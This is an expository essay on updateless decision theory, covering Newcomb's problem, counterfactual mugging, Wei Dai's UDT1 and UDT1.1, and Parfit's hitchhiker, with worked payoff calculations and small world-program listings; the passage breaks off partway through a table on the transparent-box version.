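# Updateless decision theory and how an algorithm's overall behaviour determines whether it is run

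## Choosing an act and choosing a policy: the background to 2009

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent first chooses the complete plan of responses that would serve it best, using the probabilities it held before it observed anything. It then does whatever that plan assigns to the situation it has met. In the more familiar approach, the agent observes first, revises its probabilities, and then picks the act that now looks best. According to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai set out the first version of UDT in August 2009 in a post on LessWrong, a discussion site then a few months old.

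The order usually makes no difference. It can matter a great deal when somebody predicts how the agent would respond and arranges the agent's situation accordingly, and most of the puzzles behind UDT contain such a predictor. The best known of these puzzles is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

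Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the conditions as follows. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nobody touches the boxes after that. The forecast is right with probability R whichever choice she makes, and she knows R. She has ample time to think, and she cares only about the money from this one episode.

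| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them. It takes the expected payoff conditional on each act:

One box: R × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000 = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

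One-boxing pays more on average when R exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. At R = 0.9, one-boxing averages $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the guaranteed $1,000. If it were only ten times as much, the threshold would be 0.55.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they bring about. Nothing she does now can alter the contents of the opaque box, so CDT uses one and the same probability p that the million is there for both acts:

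One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p, and R does not affect the comparison. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, one-boxing is auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a sign of a full box but does not cause the box to be full.

One-boxers point out that people who choose as they do usually leave with a fortune. Causal theorists reply that the problem is odd because its predictor rewards irrationality, and that each one-boxer would have left with $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and sides with CDT. He argues that two-boxing is right whenever the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns, and makes an exception only for a predictor that simulates the chooser's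 thoughts.

EDT's answer also depends on what the chooser has learned. Neal describes a case in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Given everything she now knows, taking one box is worth nothing and taking both is worth $1,000, so EDT also takes both. The calculations above hold only if nothing she knows while deliberating changes her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given her choice.

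### Algorithms, inputs, runs and policies

Treating the agent as something that computes helps to state the alternative precisely. Its *algorithm* is the fixed procedure that turns what it knows and observes into a choice. An *input* is all the information available to the algorithm when it must choose, including memories as well as present observations. A *run* is one execution of the algorithm on some input, whether in the agent itself or in a predictor's simulation of the agent. A *policy*, written f, is a function that assigns an output to every possible input, so f(x) is the output for input x.

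Suppose an algorithm decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, and its only possible inputs are "rain" and "dry". With two inputs and two outputs, there are four policies: always take it, never take it, take it only in rain, or take it only when dry. On a dry morning, an algorithm that takes the umbrella only in rain behaves the same as one that never takes it, but their policies differ because they would act differently in rain. Somebody who understood both algorithms could tell them apart even on a dry day, and could decide to treat them differently.

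In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent has only one possible input, the sight of the two boxes with the opaque one shut. A policy then specifies a single act, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. EDT and CDT disagree about whether to let the prediction vary with the choice in this problem. Whether to plan before or after observing is a separate question, which arises only when there are at least two possible inputs.

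### When updating first and planning first agree

Suppose that exactly one input will arrive, that the policy has no influence on which one it is, and that the payoff after an input depends only on the output the agent gives to that input. Let P(x) be the prior probability of input x, meaning the probability before any observation, and let U(x, a) be the expected utility of output a once x has arrived. The expected utility of a policy is then

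EU(f) = Σₓ P(x) · U(x, f(x))

Each input contributes one term to the sum, and that term depends only on the policy's output for that input. Changing f("rain") does not affect the "dry" term. So maximising each term separately maximises the sum. Since P(x) only scales its term, the best output for x is the output a with the highest U(x, a).

An agent that updates before choosing looks for that same output. If w ranges over the ways the world might be, and u(w, a) is the utility of giving output a in world w, then U(x, a) = Σ_w P(w | x) · u(w, a), where P(w | x) is the agent's posterior probability for w after taking x into account. The planner's sum already includes these posterior probabilities. Planning ahead therefore still uses information, because the plan can assign a different output to each thing the agent might learn.

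Suppose rain has probability 0.3. In rain, taking the umbrella is worth 8 and leaving it 0; on a dry day, taking it is worth 5 and leaving it 10. Always taking it has an expected value of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9. Never taking it scores 7, taking it only when dry 3.5, and taking it only in rain 9.4. An agent that waits, sees rain and compares 8 with 0 takes the umbrella, as the best policy requires. The planner's formula leaves the agent's action unconstrained only for inputs with prior probability zero, because they add nothing to the sum.

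In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) write that conditioning on one's observations is usually the best policy, and that an agent that selects policies can choose it, whereas an agent that always conditions cannot adopt a different policy when one would do better. Selecting a policy therefore never does worse when judged from before the observation. Critics dispute whether that is the right point from which to judge.

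### Two ways the agreement fails

Both of the independence assumptions can break. Without them the formula becomes

EU(f) = Σₓ P(x | f) · U(x, f)

Here P(x | f) is the probability of receiving x if the agent's policy is f, and U(x, f) is the expected utility after x given the entire policy f. The simpler formula is the special case where P(x | f) is the same for every f and U(x, f) depends on f only through f(x).

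An agent's response to one input can change its payoff after another. Suppose someone sells a bicycle to a stranger who judges character well and whom the seller will never meet again. There is a 10% chance that a fault will appear, whatever the seller is like. The buyer pays $110 if he foresees that the seller would refund $50 for a fault, and $100 if he foresees a refusal. The money goes into an account that the seller will not look at until later, so the only possible inputs are "fault" and "no fault". A policy of refunding is worth $110 − 0.1 × $50 = $105, and a policy of refusing is worth $100. But once the buyer reports a fault, refunding costs $50 and cannot raise the price already paid, so CDT refuses. EDT also refuses, because it expects $110 − $50 = $60 given that the seller refunds and $100 given that the seller refuses. Even when no fault appears, the seller receives the extra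 $10 only if the seller would have refunded the buyer for a fault. Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in March 2009, has this structure in a much starker form.

*A policy can also change which inputs occur.* Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a case they call counterfactual blackmail. A software agent has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher who holds its source code can predict it perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that will crash the market a day after its release, costing the two of them at least $150 million each, unless the agent first wires him $100 million. He releases the virus only if he is sure that the agent will pay. An agent with a policy of paying therefore receives the demand and loses $100 million, while one with a policy of refusing never receives it and loses nothing. Once the demand has arrived, however, paying costs $100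 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so an agent that updates on the demand before choosing will pay, whether it follows CDT or EDT. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

The refusing agent is protected by how it would respond to an input it never receives. In Parfit's hitchhiker and the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the outcome also depends on how the agent's policy affects which inputs it receives.

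### Binding oneself in advance

The bicycle seller and the software agent would both profit from restricting their own later choices before anyone makes a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes several ways of doing this. An employee can join a savings scheme that penalises withdrawals. Odysseus had his companions tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. People usually take such measures because they will want something different later. They value a reward more as it comes near, so they can come to prefer a small pleasure close at hand to a larger one further off.

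With predictors, the conflict arises even though the agent's wants never change. Suppose an agent that follows CDT can bind itself to taking one box before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines it, with R = 0.9. Its choice of policy comes before the forecast and causally affects it. The agent can expect $900,000 if it binds itself, but only $101,000 if it doesn't, because it will then take both boxes. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $799,000 to be bound. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the bond's only effect is to keep the agent from taking the extra $1,000, so by the same theory it should be willing to pay up to $1,000 to be free. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* uses that term for this kind of disagreement between an earlier and a later self over what the later self should do.

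Causal theorists can answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on CDT does, that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, if one has the chance, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. On this view, an agent without the disposition may have prepared badly, but it should still take both boxes once it faces the choice. This defence is coherent. The two sides disagree about whether the merit of a policy carries over to the acts that belong to it, and UDT holds that it does.

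A different difficulty is that CDT's advice about binding oneself depends on when the agent commits. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers which policy is best *ex ante*, meaning the one an agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time, before it faced the problem. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to one-box. But if the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT still recommends two-boxing from any moment after the birth, because no commitment can then affect the forecast. The paper therefore uses EDT to judge ex ante optimality, since EDT lets the forecast vary with the policy whether or not the policy causes the forecast.

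Soares and Fallenstein find the same drift in CDT's advice in a prisoner's dilemma between identical copies. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If p is the probability that the other cooperates, CDT values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, so it defects. An agent that follows CDT and can rewrite itself before it is copied will turn itself into a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it is offered the same rewrite just after the copying, it declines, even though the game ahead is the same, because its choice can no longer causally affect the other copy.

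Soares and Fallenstein therefore propose an agent that acts as it would have committed itself to act, without having to make the commitment in advance. The agent compares whole mappings from observations to actions, picks the best, and takes the action that mapping assigns to what it has observed. They add that this is only half of UDT. If such an agent still works out the consequences of its policy causally, it remains vulnerable to anyone who copied its source code beforehand. The other half of the theory is to treat the choice as the output of an algorithm that may be running in several places.

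### Earlier theories that chose whole plans

Some of the ideas behind updateless decision theory predate 2009. In game theory, a player's strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move for every position in which the player might have to act, including positions that the plan itself prevents. But game theorists did not generally conclude that a player should follow the best plan at a position where it recommends a move that is worse when that position is considered alone.

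The philosopher David Gauthier did argue for something like that. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compared a "straightforward maximiser", who always takes the act with the highest expected utility, with a "constrained maximiser", who keeps to fair cooperative arrangements with others disposed to do the same. On MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because of what it yields in dealings with similar people, and once one has it, it is rational to act on it. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, explains that others can expect a straightforward maximiser to defect, so they leave him out of ventures that would have profited him. The constrained maximiser benefits "not in the choices he makes" but in the opportunities that come his way. In the notation above, the advantage lies in P(x | f). It also depends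 on other people being able to tell the two dispositions apart, and Gauthier discussed at length what happens when they can do so only imperfectly.

In McClennen's own theory, resolute choice, the agent adopts a plan and then carries it out. McClennen holds that the agent still acts on their preferences, since when the time comes they prefer the planned act because it belongs to the plan, even if they would have ranked the outcomes alone differently.

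Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 is a hard test for both Gauthier and McClennen. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day. You will receive the money hours before you are due to drink, and you can keep it even if you don't. Gauthier and McClennen hold that someone who did well to adopt the plan of drinking should carry it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on dynamic choice, many readers take that as a reason to reject their theories.

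Resoluteness of this kind also needs a plan that the agent actually made. Somebody who meets Newcomb's problem without ever having thought about it has no plan to keep, and neither does the agent whose predictor read its DNA at birth. Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) was the book that came closest to removing this condition. Drescher set out to show how a machine in a mechanical, perhaps fully deterministic universe can make genuine choices, and he modelled choosing as reasoning about what would happen if one took each possible action. He applied this to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If defecting is the right choice for you, it is also the right choice for a counterpart who reasons as you do, so your cooperating can entail the other's cooperation without causing it. This argument needs no earlier promise or plan, so it works equally well for an agent considering the problem for the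 first time.

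## 2009 and 2010: from the best output to the best policy

### Counterfactual mugging

Drescher's argument concerns a counterpart whose choice the agent does not yet know. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent already knows the result of a coin toss. Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin fell tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had fallen heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega can work out what you would have done without asking you.

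Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. You had not heard of the game before the toss, so you could not have signed a contract that would fine you $1,000 for refusing. You will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot earn you a reputation. The coin is deterministic, so a believer in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics cannot appeal to branches of reality in which it landed heads. A reader later pointed out that in 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported an earlier version of the problem, by someone named Korff.

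Once Omega has asked, an agent that follows CDT refuses to pay, because paying costs $100 and has no other effect. An agent that follows EDT also refuses, even though it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because here it has already learned that the coin fell tails. Given tails, it expects to end up $100 poorer if it pays than if it refuses. Its choice is still evidence about what Omega would have done on heads, but it knows that heads did not occur.

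An agent that compares policies from before the toss gets a different answer. Refusing is worth nothing on either side of the coin. Paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

Heads and tails are equally likely under every policy, but the payoff after heads depends on the policy's output for tails. The bicycle seller with a policy of refunding is in a similar position, but receives the higher price whether or not a fault appears, whereas Omega pays the $10,000 only after heads, when it asks for nothing.

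### World programs and the best output

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, published five months later, Dai (2009) set out a procedure that pays Omega. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI, or more exactly the AI's decision algorithm, S. S has access to its own source code, receives an input X as a string of bits, and has to return an output Y. "Run S" doesn't explain how to choose Y, because the aim is to work out what S should be.

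Dai begins by asking what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of some other output Z. Any program that calls S on X will receive Y, so anyone who knows the rest of the program can work out what changes. The output also has logical consequences for programs that never call S. They may call a different algorithm, S′, which always returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output, or the same output on only some inputs. This matters for predictors such as Omega, which may forecast your answer without running your algorithm.

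A *world program* describes the physical universe as a program that calls S. An agent that does not know which program describes its universe keeps a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on. An *execution history* is a complete record of how one of these programs runs. A utility function U represents the agent's preferences over lists of histories, E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, with one history for each program. If what the agent wants in one program does not depend on what happens in another, U reduces to a probability for each program and a separate utility for each of its histories.

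The choice itself then proceeds as follows:

1. S receives the input X.
2. For each output Y that S could return, a subroutine that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" assigns a probability to every list of histories, on the supposition that S returns Y on X.
3. S multiplies the utility of each list by its probability and adds up the results.
4. S returns the output with the highest total.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this more compactly. If M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to the histories E when S returns Y on X, then S chooses Y to maximise

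EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

For each pair of X and Y, the probabilities M(X, Y, E) must add up to 1. Apart from that, the definition leaves M almost completely open. Dai describes how to handle mathematical uncertainty as an open problem, and treats maximising expected utility under such uncertainty as a placeholder until someone solves it. A second open problem is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Dai nevertheless suggests that the list should by default cover every mathematical structure, since nobody can rule out that all of them exist. UDT1, as Dai later named this version, therefore has a large gap in its specification, which later researchers tried to fill with formal proofs and other methods.

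Dai's first example is a short program for counterfactual mugging, in which the agent starts with $100. With heads and tails as Nesov has them (Dai's code swaps the two), it amounts to this:

```
world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin = tails and S("tails") = pay:
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin = heads and Predict(S, "tails") = pay:
        balance = balance + 10000
```

The agent's utility is its average balance over the two outcomes of the coin. If the prediction is always right, the balances are:

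| | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| S pays on "tails" | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| S refuses on "tails" | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is the $4,950 that Nesov calculated. The program uses the output of S on "tails" twice, once directly and once through Predict, and S takes both uses into account even though it has received the input "tails".

A fallible predictor changes the figures but not the method. Suppose the prediction matches what S would really do with probability q, whichever output S returns. The average balances are then

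Pay: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000q) = 50 + 5,000q

Refuse: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000(1 − q)) = 5,100 − 5,000q

Paying is better when 10,000q exceeds 5,050, that is, when q exceeds 0.505. At q = 0.6, the payer averages $3,050 and the refuser $2,100. As in Newcomb's problem, the threshold is one half plus the cost divided by twice the prize.

### Bayesian behaviour without updating

S never revises a probability in this procedure, but Dai explains how it still uses its observations. When S receives X, some of the programs on its list may neither call S on X nor contain anything else that depends logically on what S returns for X. These programs run the same way whatever S returns for X, so they add the same amount to the expected utility of every output. S can therefore leave them out of the comparison without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

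In the umbrella example, this gives the same answer as updating. Rain has probability 0.3, and when it rains, taking the umbrella is worth 8 and leaving it is worth 0. The dry world never calls S on the input "rain", so it contributes the same constant c to both options. On receiving "rain", S therefore compares 0.3 × 8 + c with 0.3 × 0 + c. A Bayesian drops c, divides by 0.3, and compares 8 with 0, which ranks the options in the same order. In counterfactual mugging, the heads case still affects the comparison, even though Omega makes no request in it, because Predict(S, "tails") depends on what S returns on "tails".

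Dai's second example uses an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears, and it wants the highest average total score over all the orders in which the ten balls might come out. Its input is the list of colours drawn so far.

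Nothing in the world program mentions updating, but the best thing for S to return is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. Take the moment after one red ball. Half of the possible orders begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the next ball is red too. The other half begin with white, so they never call S on the input "red" and do not affect the comparison. If S answers p, the part of the average score that depends on p is

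½ × [4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p)]

and it is highest at p = 4/9. A Bayesian who had conditioned on the first red ball would say 4/9 as well.

In the sample run that Dai prints, the answers fall from 0.5 to 0.444 and then 0.375 as two red balls appear, and reach 0 once all five red balls have appeared. The total score is about −7.98. It would be the same for any order, because there are 252 possible sequences of five reds and five whites, and the probabilities given to the colours that appear always multiply to 1/252.

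Dai adds that S could approximate the right answers by brute force, generating random functions from histories to predictions, calculating the average score of each, and keeping a good one. This search compares whole policies, whereas the official procedure compares only the outputs for the input S has received. Dai had assumed that the two methods would give the same result.

### Has someone who saw tails any reason to pay?

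UDT1 shows that an agent can pay Omega and still respond sensibly to ordinary evidence. Readers argued under Nesov's post about whether it should pay. Several objected that the coin has already landed and there will be no second round, so handing over $100 cannot raise the chance of getting $10,000. That chance may have been one half before the toss, but the agent is choosing after it, when the chance is zero.

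One reply is to imagine that the coin had fallen heads, and that Omega had told you it would have given you $10,000 if its simulation of you had paid. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person, which includes paying when the coin falls tails. The last step is true almost by definition, because with a perfect predictor, nobody who would refuse on tails can be predicted to pay. But a causal theorist can accept this and still say that anyone who knows the coin fell tails is better off as a refuser.

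Another reader compared the problem to an everyday case. A company is selling $100 tickets for a prize of $10,000, and only two are left. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Most commenters thought you should pay him, and one noted that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you also have a friendship with Bob to maintain, and you may want him to do such favours again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if he had foreseen that you would not repay him for a losing ticket. If he would not have kept them, the case lacks the feature that makes Nesov's problem hard.

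One counter-example to the argument for paying is No-mega, a predictor as reliable and honest as Omega that gives $10,000 to people who would have *refused* Omega's request and nothing to people who would have paid. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p, and otherwise Omega. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Some defenders answered that No-mega is irrelevant because Omega is the one who has appeared. An updateless agent cannot use that answer, because it would be revising its probabilities after Omega arrived. To justify paying, it must have considered No-mega much less likely than Omega from the start. The example shows that the right policy depends on a prior over predictors, which Nesov's description does not specify, but it does not show that paying is a mistake.

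The case for paying is stronger in a symmetric version of the problem. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it fallen the other way. Somebody who always pays is certain to end up $9,900 richer, while somebody who always refuses gets nothing. The advantage of paying therefore no longer depends on averaging in an outcome that did not happen.

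An EDT agent might pay in the symmetric version without giving any weight to outcomes it knows to be unreal. If its choice on tails is good evidence of what it would have done on heads, then paying is evidence that the $10,000 is coming. Such an agent could consistently pay here and refuse in Nesov's original problem. But the requests on heads and tails are different inputs, and an agent's responses to them need not match. An agent that treats its responses as unconnected, as a CDT agent does, refuses both times and forgoes a sure gain. The symmetric version is therefore a strong argument against always ignoring what one would have done.

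An agent using UDT1 has a more direct reason to pay. Its utility function covers the histories of every program on the list, including the one in which the coin falls heads, and seeing tails does not change that function. The agent therefore gives up $100 in one history to get $10,000 in another that it counts equally. There are several ways to interpret these preferences. The agent may regard all the candidate worlds as equally real. It may think that only one is real but still care about the others in proportion to how probable they once seemed. Or it may care only about doing the act that a fixed standard ranks highest, much as someone might keep a promise regardless of the consequences. In that case, the heads history is part of the calculation that defines the right act.

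None of this gives a reason to pay to somebody who cares only about what actually happens and knows that the coin fell tails. A person who builds an agent and will collect its earnings has a reason to make it pay, because the builder does not know how the coin will fall, but the agent does know when it meets Omega. Both sides accept the arithmetic and disagree about whether the builder's reason is still a reason for the agent.

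### Two numbered copies

In both versions of the mugging, S can work out the value of paying on one input without knowing what it would return on any other. Even in the symmetric version, paying on tails costs $100 if the coin falls tails and brings $10,000 if it falls heads, which is worth $4,950 on average whatever S does on heads. In February 2010 Dai published a problem in which the best output on one input depends on the output on the other. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option. The copies have the same algorithm, and both want the total to be as high as possible.

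There is one world program, which calls S once on the input "1" and once on the input "2". The four possible policies give these totals:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

A winning policy is easy to pick from the table, but UDT1 does not compare the rows. Copy 1 considers what would follow if S returned A on "1". That depends on what S returns on "2", which the supposition leaves open. Suppose the mathematical intuition assigns each possible output of copy 2 a probability of one half, whatever copy 1 does. A and B are then each worth $10 on average, and copy 1 needs a rule to break the tie. If the rule is to prefer A, copy 2 follows the same rule and also returns A, so they get nothing. If the intuition instead assigns a high probability to the copies choosing alike, because they reason alike, both options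 are worth close to nothing and the copies face the same tie.

A designer could make UDT1 win by rigging its mathematical intuition to be certain that the other copy returns B when the input is "1", and that the other copy returns A when the input is "2". Copy 1 would then choose A and copy 2 would choose B, so both expectations would be correct. Dai's problem therefore does not prove that every possible UDT1 agent loses. But the designer must already know the solution to do this, and could use the same trick to make an agent choose the worst option. The mathematical intuition is meant to be a general procedure for working out consequences, and nothing in the definition of UDT1 implies that such a procedure would treat the two inputs in opposite ways.

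The problem can also arise without ties. Suppose two copies, with the inputs "left room" and "right room", each press one of two buttons. They get $100 each if both press the first button, $200 each if both press the second, and nothing if they press different ones. If each copy is confident that the other will press the first button, each does best by pressing it too, so they get $100 each instead of $200. Under the best policy, every output is the best one given all the others, but a policy can meet this condition without being the best. An agent that checks one output at a time can therefore settle on a policy that is far from the best.

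### UDT1.1

Dai's corrected version, named UDT1.1, has the agent consider every complete mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at its own input. The agent works out what would follow if it implemented each mapping, selects the best, and then returns the output that mapping assigns to its input. A comment in the August 2009 discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory* had proposed a similar idea, in which S imagines its creator, with unlimited time and computing power, drawing up a giant lookup table with the best output for every input, and returns the entry for X. Another reader nicknamed this "pass the buck" decision theory.

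In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition now takes a policy f in place of a single input and output. M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would have the histories E if the algorithm implemented f. The agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

for every f and finds the policy f\* with the highest value. On input X it returns f\*(X). The search does not depend on the input, so an agent that remembers f\* never has to repeat it. Since an input includes the agent's memories, f can also describe a plan that unfolds over time, with later outputs that depend on what happened earlier.

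In Dai's problem two policies tie for first place at $20, so both copies need the same rule for breaking the tie. They can use alphabetical order, which puts the policy that returns A on "1" and B on "2" before the policy that returns B on "1" and A on "2". Both copies carry out the same search and apply the same rule, so they arrive at the same f\*. Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B. UDT1 could also have used alphabetical order, but it would have applied it to the individual outputs A and B, and both copies would have returned A. If each copy separately made a random choice between the two winning policies, they would succeed only half the time.

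This solution relies on the copies having the same preferences. Suppose two agents with the same algorithm but different preferences again win only by choosing differently. If the first chooses C and the second D, they get 4 and 5. If the first chooses D and the second C, they get 5 and 4. The agents prefer different combinations, so searching for the policy with the highest utility no longer leads them to the same one. A shared tie-break would coordinate them, but one of them would have reason to want a different one.

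UDT1.1 also takes far more computation than UDT1. With |Y| possible outputs and |X| possible inputs, UDT1 compares |Y| outputs each time it chooses, while UDT1.1 has to compare |Y| to the power |X| policies. If the input is a string of five bits, there are 32 possible inputs, and even with two outputs there are about 4.3 billion policies. At ten bits the number of policies has more than 300 digits. An agent that cannot put a limit on how much it will remember has infinitely many possible inputs, and a search that checks the policies one by one will never finish. UDT1.1 is best understood as a definition of what the agent should return, not as a practical way to find it.

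### Choosing a policy and ignoring the observation

Some authors describe the remedy for problems like counterfactual mugging as choosing a policy instead of an act, and others as not updating on what one has observed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) argues that an agent has to do both to act as it would have committed itself to act.

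An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows for direct causal influence. A *mechanised* causal graph gives each variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule. If the agent makes only one decision, this rule is its policy. An accurate prediction of D depends on the rule, and D itself depends on both the rule and what the agent observes. Decision theories can therefore differ in whether they evaluate D or the rule, and in whether they hold the observation fixed.

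Counterfactual mugging shows what goes wrong if an agent makes only one of these changes. Suppose it compares policies but first conditions on having seen tails. Conditioning removes the heads case, and the $10,000 with it, from the calculation. A policy of paying on tails is then worth −$100 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, just as when the agent was comparing acts. MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct any reasonable problem in which choosing a rule while conditioning on the observation differs from choosing an act while conditioning on it. They therefore prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

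UDT1 pays Omega without comparing complete policies because it evaluates what S returns on X, together with everything that depends on that output, including predictions, rather than a single physical act. In effect, it chooses one entry of the decision rule and leaves the observation out of the calculation. MacDermott and colleagues note that the original formulation of functional decision theory (FDT), a later relative of UDT, also chooses only the output for the current observation, and they warn against confusing this with updating. An agent can therefore be updateless and still fail Dai's problem of the numbered copies.

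Their classification also separates updatelessness from the question of how an agent's choice is connected to the rest of the world. Besides evidential and causal theories it includes functional ones, which trace the logical effects of the algorithm's having a certain output. Each of these comes in a version that updates and a version that does not. The six theories give different advice in Newcomb's problem, in the version where both boxes are transparent, and in the prisoner's dilemma between identical copies:

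| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, the three theories that update take both boxes, and the three updateless theories take only one. Updating makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because nothing the copies observe distinguishes one situation from another. Updateless CDT also defects, for the same reason as ordinary CDT.

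UDT is harder to classify. MacDermott and colleagues write that Dai intended it to be evidential, but they prefer to group it with FDT, though they concede that neither theory has a formal definition precise enough for a proper comparison. An updateless evidential agent needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, which it could in principle estimate by watching how similar agents fare. A functional agent needs to know what would follow if its algorithm returned something else, and MacDermott and colleagues say nobody can yet explain how it could learn this, even in principle. The mathematical intuition in Dai's theory would have to provide the same knowledge.

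## How a policy settles which inputs the algorithm ever receives

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a puzzle from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the agent's own policy determines which input it receives, rather than a coin as in counterfactual mugging. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with dollar amounts. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she is extraordinarily good at detecting lies, so she rescues only people who will pay. For him, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

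Suppose first that the driver never misjudges anyone. The hitchhiker's fate turns on his response to a single input, "safe in the city", so there are two policies to compare. If death counts as $0, they are worth:

Pay: $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000

Refuse: $0

A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay once in the city never gets there, so his algorithm never receives the input "safe in the city". He dies because of the output it would have given for that input.

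Agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay once they are safe because they already know they have been rescued, just as they refuse to pay Omega after the coin lands tails. An agent that can foresee this refusal cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves it behind.

The case for paying is easier to accept here than in counterfactual mugging. Someone who pays Omega on tails loses $100 and would have gained only if the coin had landed heads, whereas the hitchhiker who pays has actually gained. A causal theorist can still point out that anyone standing in the city does better by keeping the money. If the driver is infallible, no one who would follow that advice reaches the city. If she is right 99% of the time, one refuser in a hundred gets there, keeps the $1,000, and ends up better off than any payer. But refusers average only $10,000, against $989,010 for payers.

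### Two transparent boxes

Newcomb's problem acquires the same feature if both boxes are transparent, a version that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher. The small box always holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the big box only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees what is in the boxes before choosing, so it has two possible inputs, "full" and "empty", which describe the big box. As a world program, with S for the agent's algorithm, the problem looks like this:

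```
transparent_boxes():
    if Predict(S, "full") = one box:
        big_box = 1000000
        input = "full"
    else:
        big_box = 0
        input = "empty"
    if S(input) = one box:
        payoff = big_box
    else:
        payoff = big_box + 1000
```

With two inputs and two outputs, there are four policies. A *reached input* is one that the real agent receives, given its policy. The third and fourth columns below are for a predictor that is always right, and the last column is for one that is right 99% of the time.

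| Output on "full" | Output on "empty" | Reached input | Payoff | Average at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | "full" | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | "full" | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
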